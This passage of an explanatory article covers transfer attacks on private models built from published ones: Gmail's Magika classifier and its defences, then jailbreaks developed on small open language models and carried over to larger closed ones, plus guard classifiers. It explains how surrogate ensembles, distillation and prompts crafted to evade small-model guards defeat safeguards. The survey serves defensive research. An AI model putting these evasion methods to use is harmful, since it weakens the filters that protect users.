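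Another defence changes which bytes the private model reads. It still reads 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but Google secretly shifts each piece by up to a few hundred bytes and varies its length. A byte the attacker changes may then fall outside all three pieces, or appear somewhere the attacker didn't expect. This greatly weakened attacks from a single surrogate.

But the attacker can train surrogates with many different shifts. With up to 4,096 surrogates, the success rate rose above 90%. If each took a week to train, training them all on one graphics card would take nearly 80 years. Magika reaches high accuracy in the first few of its 30 epochs, so an attacker could save much of that time by stopping early. An approach that takes less computation is to send test files to the target and use its classifications to narrow down which bytes it reads. The attacker then needs surrogates only for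 the most likely settings.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in image defences called purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes before a classifier sees the picture. They prepared attacks using one purifier and tested them on systems that had the same classifier but a different purifier. With pixel changes capped at 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Hiding the choice of preprocessing gives little protection if the options share the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues warn that switching between purifiers at random may not help either, because one altered image can get past several of them.

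### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues also trained a private model to resist attacks prepared on the published one, much as PubDef does for images. They trained separate models against changes of up to 5, 10 and 15 bytes.

Each model resisted attacks of the size it was trained on, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. This weakness is more serious for files than for images, because a malware author can usually change 16 bytes as easily as 15, while an image attacker who makes larger changes risks visibly spoiling the picture.

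The defence also reduced the private model's accuracy, from 99% to 97% with training against 10-byte changes and to below 90% with training against 15-byte changes. Even the smaller drop triples the number of errors. Google's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week, so if its mix of files matched the test set, a drop of two percentage points would mean billions more errors a week. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue the method further. They expected that an attacker could train surrogates in the same way, but did not test this.

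### Unpairing against an attacker who repeats it

The Gmail test is the most direct evidence of how similarity unpairing performs against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues unpaired the published model from the private one with hardly any loss of accuracy. Attacks prepared using only the unpaired model transferred less well than before, as in Hong's CIFAR10 experiments.

To counter the defence, the attacker fine-tuned several new versions of the published model with the same unpairing loss, presumably penalising their similarity to the published one. The attacker then searched for changes that fooled all of them. As the number of versions grew, the attack regained most of its effect and had to change far fewer bytes to succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced attacker can probably get around unpairing.

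They don't explain why repeating the penalty works, but the reason may be that perpendicularity is symmetric. If the published model's gradients are perpendicular to the private model's, the reverse is also true. The private model is therefore an example of what the attacker is trying to find by fine-tuning, an accurate network whose gradients differ from the published model's.

The attacker is very unlikely to find that exact network. But the penalty pushes each new version away from the unusual gradients that unpairing created. To stay accurate, the new versions must rely on features that distinguish file types, and the private model probably uses many of them too. Each version may resemble the private model only slightly, but averaging strengthens what they share. In the table above, 16 surrogates with a cosine of 0.10 reach 0.25 when averaged.

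The ten epochs of unpairing take about as much computation as the 30 ordinary epochs of Magika's original training. If the attacker uses a similar number of files, each extra model takes about as much computation as training Magika from scratch. The same is true for Google, so unpairing would save it no computation over publishing a separately trained model.

An attacker with that much computing power could also ignore the published parameters and train new surrogates, which worked well against the retrained private model. This attacker already does well in Game A, and unpairing cannot change that. Magika's design is public, and its training files came from VirusTotal and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

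Nasr and colleagues do not report the penalty weight or how different the gradients became, so stronger unpairing might have resisted attack for longer. They also tested only one network on one task. A company whose training data are truly private would be better protected.

### One round of encryption

Google eventually protected Gmail by training the private model on files whose bytes are scrambled with a secret key. The software scrambles each file with the same key before the model reads it. The published Magika still reads ordinary bytes.

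The scrambling uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. AES repeats a set of operations, called a round, at least ten times. Gmail's model uses one round on each of the 96 blocks in its input. A full round does four things:

1. It replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, which gives similar bytes very different replacements.
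2. It moves the bytes to new positions within the block.
3. It mixes them in groups of four, so that each new byte depends on all four in its group.
4. It combines the result with numbers derived from the key. AES also combines the key with the block once before the first round.

Changing one byte of the file therefore changes four of the bytes that the network reads, and changing 13 can change up to 52. The attacker can't predict the new values without the key.

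A second round would spread each change across the whole block. If two files have blocks that differ in one byte, 12 of the 16 scrambled bytes still match after one round, so the network can learn patterns that files of one type share. After two rounds, all 16 differ, so the network can recognise only blocks that match exactly, and its accuracy falls sharply. Nasr and colleagues also tried a mode of AES in which each scrambled block affects the next. This reduced accuracy too much, probably because one early difference changes everything after it.

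The attacker sees what Gmail does with the file but never the scrambled bytes, so they can't compare those with the original bytes. Anyone who could make that comparison could work out the key, which is why one round would be useless for keeping a message secret.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 surrogates, each with its own key and random starting weights. Training them would take almost ten years on one graphics card, at a week each, or about five weeks on a hundred. The attacker looked for changes that fooled all 512, but succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing enough bytes at random also makes the model misclassify files. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond to the roughly 6 milliseconds Magika takes per file.

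The earlier formula may explain why so many surrogates helped so little. Networks with different keys receive different inputs, so their gradients with respect to the original file should be almost unrelated. If the cosine between any two networks' gradients were 0.001, the average gradient of 512 surrogates would have a cosine of only about 0.02 with the target's. The researchers did not measure these cosines, but the failure of 512 surrogates suggests that they were very low.

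Changing the private model also limits the harm from old releases of Magika much better than unpairing does, because Gmail no longer uses those releases' parameters or form of input.

### What the key does not protect against

Nasr and colleagues present the method only as a defence against attackers who use the published model or others like it. Someone who obtained the key and the private parameters could attack the model as easily as before. Attacks that query the private model directly also succeed more often than transferred attacks. But the researchers state that none of the attacks they describe still work on Gmail, a stronger claim than their measurements support.

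The attacker with 512 surrogates chose keys at random. Against the shifted pieces, an attacker had done better by sending test files and using the answers to narrow down the secret setting, but the researchers report no similar attempt to learn the AES key. There are far too many keys to try one by one. With only one round of AES, though, a partly correct key might scramble some bytes correctly, so an attacker might be able to guess the key piece by piece if Gmail's responses revealed enough.

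A similar problem arose with a defence that uses a secret key to alter images. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes a brute-force search for the key in which the best wrong guess gave 57% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 10% by chance. A very large number of possible keys therefore doesn't guarantee that every wrong key is useless to an attacker.

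### Whether keys would work for harder tasks

The researchers doubt that their method will work as well on harder tasks. They think it succeeds because file types differ so strongly that a network can still tell them apart after scrambling. Photographs are likely to be a problem because neighbouring brightness values mean nearly the same thing, but the AES table would replace them with unrelated numbers. Making a photograph slightly brighter would therefore completely change the network's input.

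Image defences therefore use gentler scrambling. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) divides a picture into small blocks and uses a key to rearrange or alter the pixels within each one. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya compared their own defence with an earlier one of this kind on ImageNet. The earlier one classified about 67% of images correctly under attack, but only 10% when the attacker trained a surrogate with a guessed key. Gmail's defence withstood a stronger version of that attack, which used 512 guessed keys instead of one.

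MaungMaung and colleagues started with a public network and retrained only its first and last layers on scrambled images. Their model was right on 71% of images when the attacker guessed a key and 65% when the attacker used the public network, so using the public network was the stronger attack. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 72%. That is a large loss for a content filter and much larger than PubDef's on the same dataset, though PubDef started from a different network.

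### Since the study

Google released a new version of Magika a month after the study appeared. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports support for more than 200 file types, new training data and a faster program, but doesn't mention adversarial attacks. The project's page, Google's *Magika*, still describes the classifier's use in Gmail without mentioning the secret key. Gmail's key doesn't protect other security systems that run the published model, and attackers can still download the exact parameters those systems use.

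Attackers may not even need gradients. Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, discussed the study at a security conference and showed a simpler attack on the public model that exploits how little of each file it reads. The attack worked on every one of more than 1,000 malicious scripts. Scrambling the input would not prevent it, because the information needed to identify the file is in the part the model does not read. Lagadec did not test Gmail, whose private model may read different parts of a file.

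Lagadec recommends that security systems check a file's extension as well as its contents, because the extension determines which program opens the file on most operating systems. Gmail already seemed to do this for PDFs when Nasr and colleagues tested it, so they had to remove the extension from their PDFs.

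## Small and large language models from the same developer

A language model writes text, whereas Gmail's classifier picks from a fixed list of file types. The language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats this safety training. An attacker can prepare one on a downloaded model and then try it on a larger model that a company keeps on its servers.

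### What developers say about their small models

In August 2026, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all closed (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). But Google also publishes Gemma, a family of small models that had passed a billion downloads by then, according to Farabet and Lacombe's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026). The current generation comes in four sizes, two of them for phones. Google's *Gemma 4* describes it as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, a closed model. That could mean shared data, shared methods, distillation or some mixture, so an attacker can learn little from the description about how alike the models are.

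Apple gives more detail about the five models it introduced in June 2026. Two run on its devices. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three models run on servers. All five "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them for different architectures and uses, then quantized them. The device models may therefore have more in common with the server models than separately trained networks would, but they are not just quantized copies of them.

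A small model can also be related to another company's large one. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* reports that Apple used Google's Gemini for distillation. In its own account, Apple mentions only a collaboration with Google.

OpenAI has published two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since 2019. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller suits a laptop with 16 GB of memory, according to Ruiz and Patel in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*. OpenAI's listed releases from July to early November 2026 include GPT-6 Astra but no open model. Outsiders cannot compare the gpt-oss parameters with those of OpenAI's closed models.

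Meta gives the clearest account of how a small model was derived from a larger one. Its *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as distilled from the much larger Muse Spark. Meta says in a statement carried by IT-Online that it first trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's raw scores for each next token, using a similar mix of data. It then stored the weights at about 4 bits each, which cut the memory needed from more than 55 GB to under 20 GB, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

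Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer two months before it published those of the larger teacher model, Muse Spark, in October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the larger model's size as 816 billion parameters and notes that it can run on two high-end desktop computers. An attacker with that equipment does not need the small model. However, Meta gave the open version additional safety training, so it may not behave exactly like the version Meta hosts.

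None of these family ties is evidence that a jailbreak for the small model works on the large one. That takes a measurement.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 test prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The paper defines a prompt's strength on a model as its average score across the ten answers, and counts the prompt as successful if at least one answer scores 0.5 or more.

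To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were nearest. If $G_f$ is the set of all such neighbour pairs for model $f$, the similarity of two models is

$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

If two models share 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their lists contain 156 different neighbours in total, so the score is 44/156, or 0.28. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour by chance and score 0.005. The measure works for models of any size and doesn't depend on the order in which they store their features, so it avoids the two obstacles to comparing activations directly in image models.

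Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model in each pair predicts its success on the other. Their score is the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails. Guessing would give 0.5. No highly similar pair had a low score. Scores varied widely among less similar pairs, and some were high, so an attacker may do well even with a surrogate that is not very similar to the target.

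The study's 380 pairs give only 190 separate results, because they count each combination of models in both directions and the researchers averaged the two. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but the study had only six of those, which make 15 combinations. The score measures ranking, not how often attacks succeed, so it can be high for a pair even if very few jailbreaks work on the second model.

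Similar models often also share a developer, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain why the same prompts defeat them. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make dissimilar models more alike. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. To stop the imitating model from forgetting its safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data.

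When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means they agreed on about 59 in every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change came early in a single pass through the training data. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful against the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and new attacks developed on the students, although the researchers used the best saved version of each student for the new attacks, which may overstate the result.

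The extra refusals make the result harder to interpret. If they taught the student to resist weaker jailbreaks, the jailbreaks that still worked on it would be those that work on most models, and transfer would rise even if the student had learned nothing from its teacher. Training a student on a third model's answers and testing it against the same target would help to separate the two effects. Still, the result fits the pattern in image models, where imitating a network's ordinary answers was enough to produce a useful surrogate.

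Distilling a larger model into a smaller one from the same family hardly changed how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues expected this, because developers often make the small version by distillation or train it on the same data. The small model may therefore already have most of the similarity that an attacker could add by distillation.

Compression could also make a small model less useful to someone planning an attack on the large one. In their survey of language models on local hardware, Huang and colleagues argue that pruning can delete the small weights that support refusals while leaving the model fluent. A prompt that gets past the refusals of a pruned model may have exploited damage that the large model doesn't have.

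### Evidence that family matters less

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried them unchanged on other models. The table gives success rates averaged over their two kinds of attack. For the open targets, it also gives the success rate of the initial prompts, before the researchers tuned them.

| Target | Initial prompts | Transferred attacks | Gain |
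|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 points |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 points |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8% | – |

Any advantage from attacking a model in the same family as the surrogate is too small to stand out in these results. The transferred attacks worked best on a Qwen model, but the initial prompts had also worked best on that model. The transferred attacks succeeded less often on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same generation as the surrogate, than on models from Google, Mistral and 01.AI. Measured by the gain over the initial prompts, Gemma ranks first of the six models, and the two Qwen models rank second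 and third.

Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about model families, because their experiment does not separate the effect of family likeness from the effects of model size, safety training and any filters around the closed models. They also did not measure similarity in Angell's sense, and two models from one developer can represent prompts quite differently, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

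Jailbreaks hidden in images, which many language models now accept, are another reason for caution. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, even though transfer ought to be easier with images than with words because an attacker can adjust pixel values gradually, as PGD does. Angell and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence that transfer is inconsistent. However, a result from 2024 is weak evidence about newer models such as Gemma 4, all of which process images.

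The case that matters most to a company with a closed model is an attacker using the company's small open model to develop attacks on its large closed one. Neither Angell's experiments nor the JailBound results in the table cover this case. Angell's models were all open. JailBound's surrogate came from Alibaba, and its closed targets came from other developers. A researcher could test a commercial pair by developing jailbreaks on Gemma 4 and on an unrelated open model of similar quality, then comparing how often each set succeeds against Gemini. The unrelated model would provide the baseline, as a freshly trained ResNet50 did in the image experiments.

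### Draft models

Developers also have a reason to want a small model that resembles a large one. A large language model normally runs through all its layers once for every token. A small "draft model" can save time by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one run. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. Done properly, this speeds up the large model without changing the quality of its answers.

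If the large model accepts each guess with probability $a$, and the draft model makes $k$ guesses at a time, one run produces on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With four guesses, that is about 3.4 tokens if the large model accepts 80% of them and 1.9 if it accepts half.

Meta supplies a draft model with Muse Glimmer. With this kind of drafting and 4-bit weights, Muse Glimmer can generate up to 236 tokens a second for one user on a consumer graphics card, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026). Google DeepMind also lists draft models among its Gemma releases. These draft models imitate models that anyone can already download, so they should add little risk. A draft model for a closed model would be more sensitive, because its developer would have trained it specifically to predict the closed model's output. It is uncertain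 how much this would help an attacker. In Hong's image experiments, similarity in outputs predicted shared weaknesses less well than similarity in input gradients did.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes using small models to catch jailbreaks. Companies already place separate classifiers, or guards, around their language models. A guard that reads only the prompt is quick but misses many jailbreaks. LlamaGuard 2, used this way, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had produced for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model must write the whole answer first. In the proposed system, small models write several quick answers to the prompt, and the guard reads those instead of the large model's answer.

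The idea depends on jailbreaks carrying over from large models to small ones. To check this, Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and fed them to six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The success rate of the carried-over jailbreaks varied a good deal. But a small model's share of unsafe answers differed enough between malicious and harmless prompts that a guard could use it to tell them apart.

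The system reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with the guard that reads only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with the guard that reads the large model's answer. The second figure had a standard deviation of 44.7%, so the system probably did worse in some tests. It took 97% less time than the guard that reads the answer when the large model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama. All three methods were 98% accurate on harmless prompts.

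The small models in this system don't need to be related to the large one, and most were not. They may not even need to share its weaknesses. A tiny model that seldom refuses will give a harmful answer whenever it understands a harmful request, and the guard can use that answer to identify what the prompt requested. An attacker who knows about the system would look for prompts that the large model understands and the small ones don't. This would be the language-model version of DIVA, an attack that fools one of two related image models but not the other.

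### Whether unpairing could work for text

Similarity unpairing compares two models' gradients with respect to the same input. An image gives both models the same pixel values, but each language model converts tokens into its own lists of numbers, which may differ in length between models. If both models use the same set of tokens, a company could instead compare how much each possible replacement token would change each model's loss. The Gmail experiment suggests this is workable, because unpairing reduced transfer from a single surrogate even though Magika reads bytes, which, like tokens, can't change gradually.

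Choosing a loss is harder for language models than for classifiers. A classifier's loss measures the error that an attacker wants to cause, but a language model's ordinary loss measures how well it predicts the next token. Two language models could have unrelated gradients for that loss on ordinary text and still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. The company would probably need a loss that measures how close each model is to answering a harmful request, and a large collection of such requests to calculate it on.

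Even then, the penalty would act only on small changes to the prompts used in training. Many jailbreaks instead use role play or translate the request into a language that safety training covered poorly. Both models are vulnerable to these jailbreaks because both can follow the story or read the language, and attackers can find them without using gradients.

A company could penalise similar representations instead, using a smoothed version of Angell's neighbour measure. This might greatly reduce quality. Angell and colleagues refer to a hypothesis that capable models converge on similar representations, whatever their architecture, because they model the same world. If so, a small model that represents harmless prompts very differently from a good large model may be a worse model.

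The distillation results also suggest that an attacker could undo the defence by training the unpaired model on the large model's answers to harmless questions. Tens of thousands of answers were enough to make models from different families more alike, and the questions would not look suspicious to the company. Distillation had a similar effect on Hong's unpaired image model, although there the attacker's student model learned from the published model itself.

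Making the two models less alike might also reduce the speedup from using the small one as a draft model. If the large model accepted 70% of the draft model's guesses instead of 80%, each run of the large model would produce about 2.8 tokens instead of 3.4.

### Classifiers outside the model

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on safety training and more on separate classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Safety training is part of the model's weights, and they argue that strengthening it can't stop an attacker who makes a surrogate by distillation. A separate classifier can check an answer after the model has written it, which may be easier than never writing a harmful one. It also doesn't have to be helpful, so its developer can train it for caution alone. The developer can inspect or replace it without retraining the language model.

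Their experiments did not test this argument. They show that a jailbreak can carry over from one model to another. An attacker who faces a classifier must get the same exchange past both the model and the classifier, which should be harder, especially if the developer trained the two for different tasks and on different data. But a classifier is also a neural network, with weaknesses of its own. If a company uses a public classifier, such as LlamaGuard, attackers can practise on an exact copy. If it ships a quantized version of its private classifier to phones, it is in the same position as the company with the upload filter.

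An outside classifier protects a model only when the company runs it, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out. Ruiz and Patel point out that the gpt-oss models came without content filters. OpenAI left it to users to add their own.
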